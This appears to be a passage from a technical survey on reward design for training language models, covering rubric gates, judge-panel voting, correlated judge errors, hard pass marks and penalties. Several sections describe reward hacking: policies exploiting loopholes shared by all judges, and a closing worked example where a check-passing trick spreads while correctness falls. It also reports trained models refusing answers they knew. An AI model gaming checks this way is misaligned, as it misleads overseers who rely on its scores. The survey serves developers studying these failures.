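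This is looser than an ordinary filter in that an accepted group keeps all its responses, including those that fail the rubric, because GRPO needs something to compare against. The response ranked fifth by R3 will often have a positive advantage, and the consistency gate doesn't check it. But the coverage gate can be strict. If each response has a 5% chance of meeting one awkward criterion, 44% of the groups for that prompt will fail on it, however good they are otherwise. So hard prompts can drop out here too, at least for a while.

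A separate filter runs once before training and keeps the prompts on which the reference tokens vary most. It kept 18% of the prompts for paragraph revision and 16% of the medical ones.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on each task, then had OpenAI's o4-mini compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model, showing it each pair in both orders. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

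| Training | Paragraph revision (%) | Medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric as reward, no R3 | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| R3 only | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| R3 plus rubric as reward, equal weights | 54.6 | 52.1 |
| R3 with rubric gates | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| Full DRO, with gates and prompt filter | 63.7 | 57.6 |

The gates raised R3's scores by 3.8 and 1.9 points on the two tasks. Adding the rubric to the reward instead lowered R3's scores on both, and in paragraph revision the policy again stopped revising. The paper compares this sum with full DRO, which scored 9.1 and 5.5 points higher. If the run with the sum lacked the prompt filter, the fair comparison would be with the fourth row, and the gates would still be ahead by 7.0 and 4.0 points.

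However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of the combination rule. Xu and colleagues say that both versions use the same rubric judgements, but their appendix describes two different setups. For the added reward, GPT-5 writes graded criteria, new ones are added during training, and GPT-4o does the scoring. For the gates, the frozen starting model writes and judges yes-or-no criteria. If that description is right, the rubric and the judge changed along with the rule. They also report only one weighting, so the sum may have done worse than either of its parts because it was badly tuned.

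The experiment also doesn't show that rejecting whole groups is better than vetoing individual responses. In a group where no response makes any revisions, a veto would give every response zero, which has the same effect as skipping the group. The two methods would differ on mixed groups, where a veto would make the failing responses less likely and DRO might not. The published comparisons don't test the two methods against each other.

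On unseen test prompts, the trained models met 81.4% of the criteria in paragraph revision, up from 46.2% before training, and 77.6% in medical questions, up from 51.7%. Both comparisons are between full DRO and the starting model, so the gains come from R3 and the prompt filter as well as the gates. In contract review, the gates raised the score only from 80.6 to 80.8. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the structured format of the answers, which made it hard to write thorough yes-or-no checks.

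## Voting rules for several judges and checks

A filter or gate is only as reliable as the verdicts it uses, so developers often combine verdicts from several judges. If the checks test different requirements, a response should usually have to pass them all, as in CGPO. A two-out-of-three vote on correctness, safety and format would let through an unsafe answer that was correct and properly formatted. If the judges all answer the same question, such as whether a proof is valid, the developer has more choice of voting rule.

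### Three judges and one question

The simplest rules depend only on how many judges accept a response. With three judges, they give these rewards:

| Judges that accept | Unanimity | Majority | Any one | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For pass-or-fail verdicts, taking the minimum is the same as requiring unanimity to pass. The last column subtracts a penalty for disagreement. If the penalty is more than 0.71 times the standard deviation, a response that only one of the three judges accepts scores lower than one that all three reject.

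Suppose each of three judges accepts 30% of bad responses and rejects 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, unanimity accepts $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of bad responses and rejects $1-0.95^3$, or 14.3%, of good ones. A majority vote accepts 21.6% of bad responses and rejects 0.7% of good ones. If the judges make identical errors, three verdicts contain no more information than one, so every voting rule accepts 30% of bad responses and rejects 5% of good ones.

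Real judges fall between these cases. In a simple model, all three judges share a single verdict 40% of the time and err independently the rest of the time, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.4. Each cell below gives the share of bad responses accepted, then the share of good responses rejected.

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
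| All three | 2.7% / 14.3% | 13.6% / 10.6% | 30% / 5% |
| Two of three | 21.6% / 0.7% | 25.0% / 2.4% | 30% / 5% |
| Any one | 65.7% / 0.01% | 51.4% / 2.0% | 30% / 5% |
| Four of five | 3.1% / 2.3% | 13.8% / 3.4% | 30% / 5% |
| Two of three, overruled by a rule check on half the prompts | 10.8% / 0.4% | 12.5% / 1.2% | 15% / 2.5% |

When the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, requiring unanimity accepts five times as many bad responses as it would if the errors were independent. Adding judges hardly helps, since requiring all nine of nine judges to accept would still let through 12.0% of bad responses and would reject 24.2% of good ones. Requiring four out of five rejects nearly as many bad responses as requiring three out of three, and far fewer good ones.

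The last row assumes that a rule check gives the right verdict on half the prompts and replaces the judges' vote on those prompts. This is the only rule in the table that helps when the judges all make the same errors, because the check adds information that the judges lack.

The mean has no pass mark. It gives bad responses an average reward of 0.30 and good ones 0.95, the same as a single judge, however correlated the judges' errors are. Extra judges only reduce the noise around those averages. The disagreement penalty lowers the average reward for bad responses to about zero if errors are independent, but leaves it at 0.30 if they are identical, because judges with identical errors never disagree.

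The mean and the "any one" rule also reward a policy for satisfying a single judge. The proof by Li and colleagues that sums favour the easier signal applies to any rule that treats two signals alike and rewards success on just one, so a policy may learn to satisfy only the most lenient judge.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies learn from overlapping text, go through similar training on preferences and often receive the same grading prompt. Some questions are also hard for all of them. One can express the resulting loss as a number of *effective votes*:

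$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Averaging the verdicts of three judges with a correlation of 0.4 reduces noise as much as averaging the verdicts of 1.7 independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to other panels.

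| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: several models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

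When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 independent votes. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. Human annotators disagree about many of these questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a set of preference comparisons with fixed answers.

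Choosing judges from different model families may not help much. Kohli found correlations of about 0.44 between judges in the same family and 0.39 between judges in different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. *SynthAVE* reported a larger gap, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and its panel outperformed each of its members.

A panel with more effective votes is not necessarily more accurate. The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, but their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time. The five small open models, with one prompt each, had twice as many effective votes but were right only 70.5% of the time. A developer choosing between these panels for a training reward should probably start with the frontier models.

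Judges can also share a bias even when the average correlation between their votes is low. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that a group of judges with a shared bias was wrong together on up to a fifth of the comparisons. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. But among the comparisons on which at least 75% of judges agreed, the majority was right only 79% of the time. Ranking comparisons by their support from outside the biased group raised this to 81%, while discounting correlated judges lowered it to 76%. No rule was best in every setting, and on eight datasets of factual claims neither specialised rule beat a plain majority.

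### Why training finds the shared errors

The error rates in the three-judge example describe the policy's responses before training. Suppose 1% of its bad responses contain a phrase that all three judges accept, and the judges err independently on the rest. Unanimity then accepts only 3.7% of bad responses. Training does not reinforce a trick that fools only one judge, because it earns no reward, but the phrase earns the full reward every time. The policy therefore learns to use the phrase more often, and the share of bad responses that the panel accepts rises towards 100%.

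*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that policies trained against a single judge first exploited the loophole with the highest product of two rates, how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. With a panel, the panel's acceptance rate replaces the single judge's, so voting may change which loophole a policy exploits first without closing them all.

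Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same effect for averaged scores. Write judge $j$'s error on a response as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is the part that all $J$ judges share and $u_j$ is that judge's own. If the parts are independent, the variance of the average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}$$

Averaging over more judges reduces only the error specific to each judge. For example, if 1,000 responses are equally good and the judges' errors are normally distributed, with a variance of 0.4 for the shared part and 0.6 for each judge's own part, the response that a single judge scores highest is overrated by 3.2 on average, of which 1.3 is shared error. With nine judges, the average overrating falls to 2.2, but the shared part rises to 1.9 because the choice of winner now depends more on shared error.

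Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal the part of the error that all judges share. If a response were better by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. A penalty for disagreement therefore gives no protection against shared errors. Detecting them requires an outside measure of quality, such as an exact verifier. A stronger judge can serve as a rough measure, but noise in its scores then looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

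For this reason, high agreement is weak evidence that a panel is right. Mahmoud and colleagues used three judges as a reference for detecting reward hacking, and each judge matched the majority of the other two 95–97% of the time. They still treat the panel as a stronger reference rather than as ground truth, and checked it against labels from medical and science experts.

### Ensembles of reward models

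Researchers studied the same problem earlier with *ensembles*, sets of reward models whose scores are combined. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) argued from experiments with synthetic preference labels that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels and were less optimistic.

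The researchers pretrained five copies of the same language model from different random seeds, at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This let them compare five-member ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ones whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Raw reward-model scores have no natural zero, so the minimum of five could simply be the score of whichever model tends to score lowest. They therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls scores towards zero.

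When best-of-n selection for summaries used a single reward model, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered less. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, though the more cautious rules did slightly better for summaries with smaller reward models.

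None of the ensembles stopped the reward hacking. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the policy wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes, so taking the minimum or penalising disagreement would have done little to prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads the policy to produce outputs unfamiliar to the reward models, which all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

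*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best achievable true reward. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the one that their biased average favours.

### Judge panels as training rewards

Averaging judges' scores has not prevented collapse during long training runs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems. The reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. One evaluator was the model in training, and the other three were frozen models from different developers. Like a product, this average falls sharply if even one evaluator gives "Yes" a very low probability.

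The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. However, when the researchers included the true answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy fell only slightly over a long run. This small share may have been enough because the policy had no information about which of its answers the evaluator would compare with the truth.

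Yue and Vance tested a majority vote in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026). They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. With lenient judges the models rarely learned to abstain, so the researchers raised the pass mark until the panel accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

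The training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that each model already answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those twelve answers. On new questions, the trained Qwen model refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama model refused 95%. After training with a single judge, the refusal rates were 53–82% for Qwen and 89–98% for Llama, so the vote gave no protection. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too. The models trained with single judges had not forgotten the capitals, since they gave at least 90% of the refused ones correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

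Yue and Vance also tried a vote with no judges. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples gave it. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On a 100-point scale, models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of models trained with the real answers.

However, a vote among the policy's current samples can fail badly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was trained on science questions and learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. All its samples then agreed, so each one earned the full reward. Yue and Vance's method fixes the votes before training starts, so the policy cannot raise its reward by changing them.

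Panels also take more compute, since each response needs several judgements. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a discussion instead of a vote. Several models judge separately and read one another's reasons, and if they still disagree, a final judge decides. Running such a panel at scale is too expensive, so *JudgePanel* trains one 14-billion-parameter model to write out the whole discussion. This model scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, while a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 67.1%. But because one model writes every speaker's part, the speakers may share more errors than separate judges would. The benchmark score also doesn't show how well the model would withstand a policy trained against it.

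### How strict the vote should be

A strict vote suits cases where false accepts are harmful and good responses are plentiful, such as choosing safe examples for fine-tuning. Suppose 80% of responses are good and the three judges in the example err independently. A unanimous vote then accepts a set that is 99.2% good, compared with 94.8% for a majority vote. The developer can easily replace the good responses that the unanimous vote rejects.

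The choice between a unanimous and a majority vote is harder when only 5% of responses are good. If the judges' errors are independent, 63% of the responses that pass a unanimous vote are good, compared with 20% for a majority. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, these figures fall to 26% and 17%, so requiring unanimity helps much less than it does with independent errors.

Three judges like these would not leave training short of good examples. If their errors are independent, a group of eight responses to such a prompt has a 30% chance of containing at least one good response that passes under unanimity, and a 33% chance under a majority vote. A shortage is more likely with larger panels or harsher judges. If nine independent judges each reject 20% of good responses, unanimity passes only 13% of good responses, and the chance that a group of eight contains one that passes falls to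 5%. A five-out-of-nine vote would pass 98% of good responses.

Requiring more of a model's own samples to agree can make the trained model refuse more questions whose answers it knows. When Yue and Vance required all 32 samples to agree instead of 20, the share of known former-state capitals that the trained model refused to give rose from 9% to 24% for Qwen and from 11% to 59% for Llama.

A threshold can also be too low. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen's answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47% of the time, so rewarding them taught the model to answer nearly everything. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed this. Finding the right threshold takes labelled examples, and a hundred may not be enough. On those questions, estimates of how many matching samples Qwen needed to be right half the time ranged from 15 to 31, depending on which hundred examples the researchers drew.

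## How training behaves at a hard pass mark

A voting threshold, a unit test and a safety cutoff all sort responses into passes and failures, and the reward jumps at the boundary between them. This jump affects how a policy learns even if every verdict is correct.

### The gradient on either side of the mark

A policy gradient does not need a differentiable reward. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ passes and 0 if it fails, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy passes on a given prompt. Then

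$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The policy's probabilities change smoothly with the weights $\theta$, while the reward for a given response doesn't depend on $\theta$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) notes that the average policy-gradient update under a pass-or-fail reward is the gradient of the pass probability, and that subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward doesn't change this average.

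The difficulty is that this gradient can be tiny. Suppose the scores of a policy's responses are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, and the reward is 1 for a score above $t$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the average reward with respect to $m$ is the normal density at $m - t$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(m-t)^2/2}$$

| Mean score | Pass rate | Gradient in $m$ | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
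|---|---|---|---|
| 3 below the mark | 0.13% | 0.004 | 99% |
| 2 below | 2.3% | 0.054 | 83% |
| 1 below | 16% | 0.24 | 25% |
| At the mark | 50% | 0.40 | 0.8% |
| 1 above | 84% | 0.24 | 25% |
| 2 above | 97.7% | 0.054 | 83% |
| 3 above | 99.87% | 0.004 | 99% |

If the score itself were the reward, the gradient would be 1 in every row. With a pass mark, a policy gets almost no signal to improve when it is far below the mark, where it has the most to learn, or when it is safely above it.

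A hard pass mark gives a model no incentive to improve beyond it. This is harmless when the check compares a maths answer with the known one, since a correct answer can't be made more correct, but it matters for qualities that come in degrees. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained on a single threshold can do well at that threshold and remain poor at higher ones.

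### Groups in which every response fails

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so if all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the update from one prompt when $k$ of $G$ responses pass:

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{pass}}$ is the average direction that makes the passing responses more likely, and $\bar s_{\text{fail}}$ is the same for the failing ones. With eight responses, the multiplier is 0.5 if four pass, 0.33 if one passes, and 0 if none or all pass. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the multiplier is 0 even if every response in the group is unsafe. When the multiplier is 0, only the KL penalty still acts on the group.

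Dividing by the standard deviation helps a little when successes are rare, because it triples the weight of a single pass in a group of eight. For the policy three standard deviations below the mark, this raises the average gradient from 0.004 to about 0.012, but 99% of its groups still contribute no gradient.

Groups with identical rewards are common. Bay and Yearick calculate from the solve rates of 215,608 Big-Math problems that 44% of groups of eight responses would be all correct or all wrong. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GSM8K with four responses per prompt. In one run, every response failed in 55% of groups and every response passed in another 14.5%. After 200 steps, the model's average accuracy across seven runs was 28.4%, barely above the 25.5% before training. With eight responses per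 prompt, it reached 81.7%.

The average pass rate understates how many groups have identical rewards, because some prompts are always easy and others always hard. Nie and colleagues found that, early in training, the model never solved 57.5% of the prompts and always solved 22.5%. As a result, 90% of groups of two had identical rewards. It would have been 56% if every prompt had the average pass rate of 32.5%.

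### Noise near the mark

A hard pass mark exaggerates small differences between responses that score close to it. If the mark is 0.70 and four responses score 0.20, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.95, the middle two differ by only 0.02, but one fails and the other passes.

| Score | Advantage with the pass mark | Advantage with the score as reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1 | −1.61 |
| 0.69 | −1 | +0.19 |
| 0.71 | +1 | +0.27 |
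| 0.95 | +1 | +1.15 |

The middle two responses are almost equally good, but the pass mark makes one less likely and the other more likely. If the scorer's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, a second scoring could easily reverse their order. A response exactly at the mark then has an equal chance of receiving a reward of 0 or 1, which gives the reward a variance of 0.25, a hundred times that of the score. This noise averages out over many samples, but a single group contains only a few.

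When a model scores far below the pass mark, its gradient estimate is noisy. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the estimate as almost always zero, with an occasional large spike. The ratio of a pass-or-fail reward's standard deviation to its mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This ratio is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 27 at 0.13%.

*DLER* found that, before training began, tightening the length limit from 16,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the average variance of the advantages within a prompt from 0.29 to 0.40. The model then steadily lost accuracy when trained with GRPO. Standardising advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group recovered about 3 points of accuracy at a similar response length.

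The harm also depends on where the pass mark falls. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers equally good responses whose scores are spread evenly across a band. A mark in the middle of the band gives the two responses different rewards in half of all pairs, while a mark at the edge does so in none. A mark that falls in a gap between the scores of good and bad responses therefore does no harm, and it can help by removing meaningless score differences among the good ones.

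Real reward models may not leave a gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. When the question was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, though both had won titles. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8, higher than Farah, so no pass mark could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain the reward model is and give responses with similar scores the same reward, so the reward rises in several steps. On tests of maths and instruction following, training on these stepped rewards was never significantly worse than using the raw scores, and was often much better.

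### How close to the mark policies settle

No published work seems to measure whether individual responses cluster just past a cutoff. The nearest evidence is about averages. *LACONIC* (2026) trains a model to stay within a token budget, and the model's average response length settles near that budget when it is between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. In *DLER*, responses shorten quickly at first and then lengthen again, using more of the 4,000-token limit.

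Both results concern length, where using more of the allowance can help the model get the answer right. With a quality score, there is no similar incentive to stay near the mark. In the example with normally distributed scores, a policy with its mean at the mark fails half the time, so training raises the mean further or makes the scores less variable. A policy with very consistent scores could settle just above the mark, while one with more variable scores would need a larger margin. Testing this would require score distributions from before and after training, both for a run with the pass mark and for one that used the scores directly.

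### Why zero reward is a price

Giving a failed response zero reward does not prohibit failure, because training weighs the lost reward by how often failure occurs. In the CGPO example of two styles of answer, the ambitious style gets 0.9 when it passes and the plain style always gets 0.5, so the ambitious style has a higher average reward as long as it fails less than 44% of the time.

A fine for violations lowers that figure but does not bring it to zero. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for controlling AI agents while they run, gives a simple counterexample. A safe action earns 0. A risky action earns a gain $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise breaks a rule and costs a fine $M$. The risky action has the higher average reward when

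$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 99, taking the risk raises expected reward if violations occur less than 1% of the time. Raising the penalty to 999 lowers this threshold to 0.1%. For any finite penalty, a low enough violation rate makes the risk worthwhile.

Besanson's argument allows for rewards that enforce a rule. If a developer knew that every risky strategy broke the rule at least 1% of the time, a fine above 99 would be enough in this example. A fine can fail when violations are rare and bring large gains, and developers seldom know in advance how often violations will happen.

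Under GRPO, a very large penalty also weakens the signal about which passing responses are better. Suppose three passing responses earn 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and one violation earns 0. The best response has an advantage of 1.33, and the other two passing responses each have 0.08. If the violation earns −9 instead, those advantages become 0.64 and 0.55. The violation's own advantage changes only from −1.49 to −1.73, the lowest possible value in a group of four, because dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the extra penalty.

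Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found this problem when training a model that reads images and text. The method sets limits of 10% on harmful answers and on needless refusals, and raises the penalty for each while its rate is over the limit. With standard group advantages, the penalty weight for harmful answers rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the division in the advantage calculation cancelled its effect. The model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of adversarial test prompts, compared with 8.9% after training without limits.

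Standardising the base reward and the penalty separately preserved the penalty's weight, and the share of harmful answers fell to 7.6%. The scorer also overestimated how often the model refused harmless requests, at 18% when the true rate was 2%, so training kept increasing the weight of the penalty for refusing. Correcting the scores used for the limits reduced harmful answers to 4.8%.

A safety limit enforced by an adjustable penalty still permits some violations, and the adjustments can overshoot. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a method of this kind oscillated around the limit, and 43.5% of the policies it produced during training violated it. A more cautious method that restricted its updates stayed within the limit throughout, though the experiment trained only eight parameters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead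 uses a fixed penalty and bounds the violation only on average, not for each response.

A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so training alone cannot guarantee that it never breaks a rule. A check at the time of use can block the violations it detects. Besanson tested such a check on a simulated purchasing task, and no violation of a hard rule got through when the check was exact. When the check was imperfect, the violations that got through depended on its errors.

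### Helping a policy reach the mark

A *warm start* trains the policy on good examples before reinforcement learning begins. In the normal example, raising the mean from three standard deviations below the mark to one below raises the pass rate from 0.13% to 16%. The share of groups of eight that provide a signal rises from 1% to 75%. (For a gate that stays shut because the policy almost never succeeds, Verma recommends a warm start, partial credit or easier problems first.)

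*SuperRL* (2025) trains on demonstrations for a prompt when no response in the group earns a reward, and uses the policy gradient otherwise. It reports better results than reinforcement learning alone, both on tasks where rewards are frequent and on tasks where they are rare. The demonstrations also provide information that reinforcement learning alone lacks, so the gain does not come only from avoiding groups with no reward.

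Another remedy is to discard groups with identical rewards and draw new prompts until the batch is full. At the start of *DLER*'s training, all 16 responses to nearly half the prompts received zero reward, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 succeeded on nearly 40% of prompts. Without resampling, response length settled at about 2,000 tokens despite the 4,000-token limit. Resampling led the model to use more of the limit and learn from harder problems as it became able to solve them.

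Resampling takes extra compute. If 44% of groups have identical rewards, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many groups. At a pass rate of 0.13%, the policy would have to generate about 93 groups of eight to get one whose rewards differ. Resampling makes better use of each batch, but it doesn't help with prompts the policy can't solve.

Nie and colleagues keep the uniform groups and replace the group mean with a fixed reference, so that every pass has an advantage of $+1$ and every failure $-1$. When every response in a group fails, the update makes those responses less likely and leaves more probability for others, some of which may pass. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 73.8% with four responses per prompt, and from 81.7% to 85.8% with eight. The much smaller gain with eight suggests the method mainly helps when groups are too small. As with CRPG, the updates against failures cancel out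 on average if the policy has no chance of passing.

### Partial credit and soft gates

Partial credit gives the policy more than one mark to aim for. For a score $r$ between 0 and 1, Ramasubramanian and colleagues use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 \Pr(r > \tau)\, d\tau$$

Using the score as the reward is the same as averaging the pass-or-fail reward over every possible pass mark. Some of those marks are always close to the policy's scores.

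One method averages the logarithms of the probabilities of reaching each pass mark, which gives more weight to marks that few responses reach. At each mark, it divides one unit of credit equally among the responses that pass. Three responses scoring 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore receive weights of about 0.07, 0.17 and 0.67. On a maze task, the method learned from starting policies that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, while methods that maximise the average reward failed.

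Partial credit can also reinforce wrong answers, because any answer that scores above its group's average gets a positive advantage, even if it is wrong. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that this is common early in training and on hard tasks, when most responses fail.

*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) tested whether wrong maths answers should get any reward for good reasoning. Under the hard gate, a correct answer gets at least 0.6, and more for good reasoning, while a wrong answer gets nothing. The soft gate gives wrong answers some reward, and the version without a gate adds the scores for correctness and reasoning.

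| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers with high reasoning scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.7 | 0 |
| Soft gate | 41.3 | 18.7 |
| No gate | 39.1 | 34.2 |

This favours the hard gate, but only weakly. Tu and colleagues trained on 105 of their 151 problems, so the hard gate's lead over the soft gate amounts to about two of the remaining 46. The result also depends on a judge that gave high marks to invalid reasoning. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, by contrast, a hard gate did worse than ordinary GRPO with continuous chat scores. A jump in reward is easier to justify between a valid and an invalid proof than between two chat replies of nearly equal quality.

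A sigmoid gate replaces the jump with a slope. It gives a score $r$ a reward of $\sigma\big((r-t)/\tau\big)$, where $\tau$ now sets the width of the slope. In the normal example with $\tau = 1$, the gradient three standard deviations below the mark rises from 0.004 to 0.06, but the gradient at the mark falls from 0.40 to 0.21. A response one standard deviation short of the mark receives 0.27 instead of 0. The gate also reduces noise, because it gives each response the average reward it would receive at a hard mark if its score had random errors with a logistic distribution.

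Verma uses a related gate to train a search agent. It multiplies the rewards for good behaviour by $F\sigma(F)$, where $F$ measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The factor is 0 when nothing overlaps, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a fully correct answer. One of Verma's reasons for the smooth gate is that it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy gradients don't need a differentiable reward. The better reason is that an almost correct answer can earn more than a completely wrong one. Verma's ablations don't include a hard gate, so we can't tell from them how much the smoothness helped.

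### Moving the mark

A developer can also raise the mark as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that, among groups with identical rubric scores, 95.5% had every response at 0.8 or higher and 2.2% had every response at 0.2 or lower. Its method therefore changes the rubric during training so that the scores still distinguish between good responses. In the normal-distribution example, raising the mark whenever the policy's mean gets one standard deviation above it would keep the gradient from falling below 0.24 while the mean is above the mark.

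*DLER* does something similar for length. One version shortens the limit on questions that the model already answers reliably and allows more tokens on harder ones. This cut response lengths by a further 15% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 11% for the 7-billion one. However, *The Halt Vector* set a separate length limit for each problem and found that a signal on more prompts does not guarantee better training.

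Moving the pass mark suits qualities that come in degrees, such as length and writing style. A lower mark for proof validity would reward invalid proofs, so a developer can instead start with easier problems and keep the standard the same.

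## How models learn to pass a check without doing the task

Real checks accept some bad responses, and a gate raises the reward for getting a bad response accepted. Suppose a reward gives correctness a weight of 0.4, and clarity and brevity 0.3 each. Under a weighted sum, a short, clear, wrong answer earns 0.6 if the correctness check rejects it and 1 if the check accepts it, so fooling the check adds 0.4. If the other rewards count only when the answer passes the check, the same answer earns 0 or 1, so fooling the check adds 1. With this gate, fooling the check is the only way to earn any reward on a problem the policy can't solve.

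### A trick that starts rare

Suppose a model's honest attempts pass 60% of the time and are correct whenever they pass. One response in a thousand uses a trick that always passes and is never correct. In each round, the model tries new problems and the developers fine-tune it on the responses that pass, so it learns to use each approach as often as it appears in those responses. If honest attempts get no better, the odds that a response uses the trick rise by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, per round.

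| Round | Responses using the trick | Pass rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 60.5% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| 14 | 56.1% | 82.4% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 98.6% | 2.1% |

By round 10, the pass rate has risen by about 6 points and correctness has fallen by about 8, so a developer who watches only the pass rate would think the model was steadily improving.

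Filtering preserves the mix of passing responses only within a single prompt. Across prompts, the trick becomes more common because it passes on every problem, while honest attempts fail on some. Its advantage shrinks as the model gets better at the task. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, the trick would take about 135 rounds to make up half the responses, instead of 14.

A weighted sum can also slow the trick down. With the weights above, and every response short and clear, honest attempts would earn 0.84 on average. If the developers kept each response with a probability equal to its reward, the trick would take about 40 rounds to reach half. (GRPO would remove this difference, since the two rewards differ only in shift and scale.)

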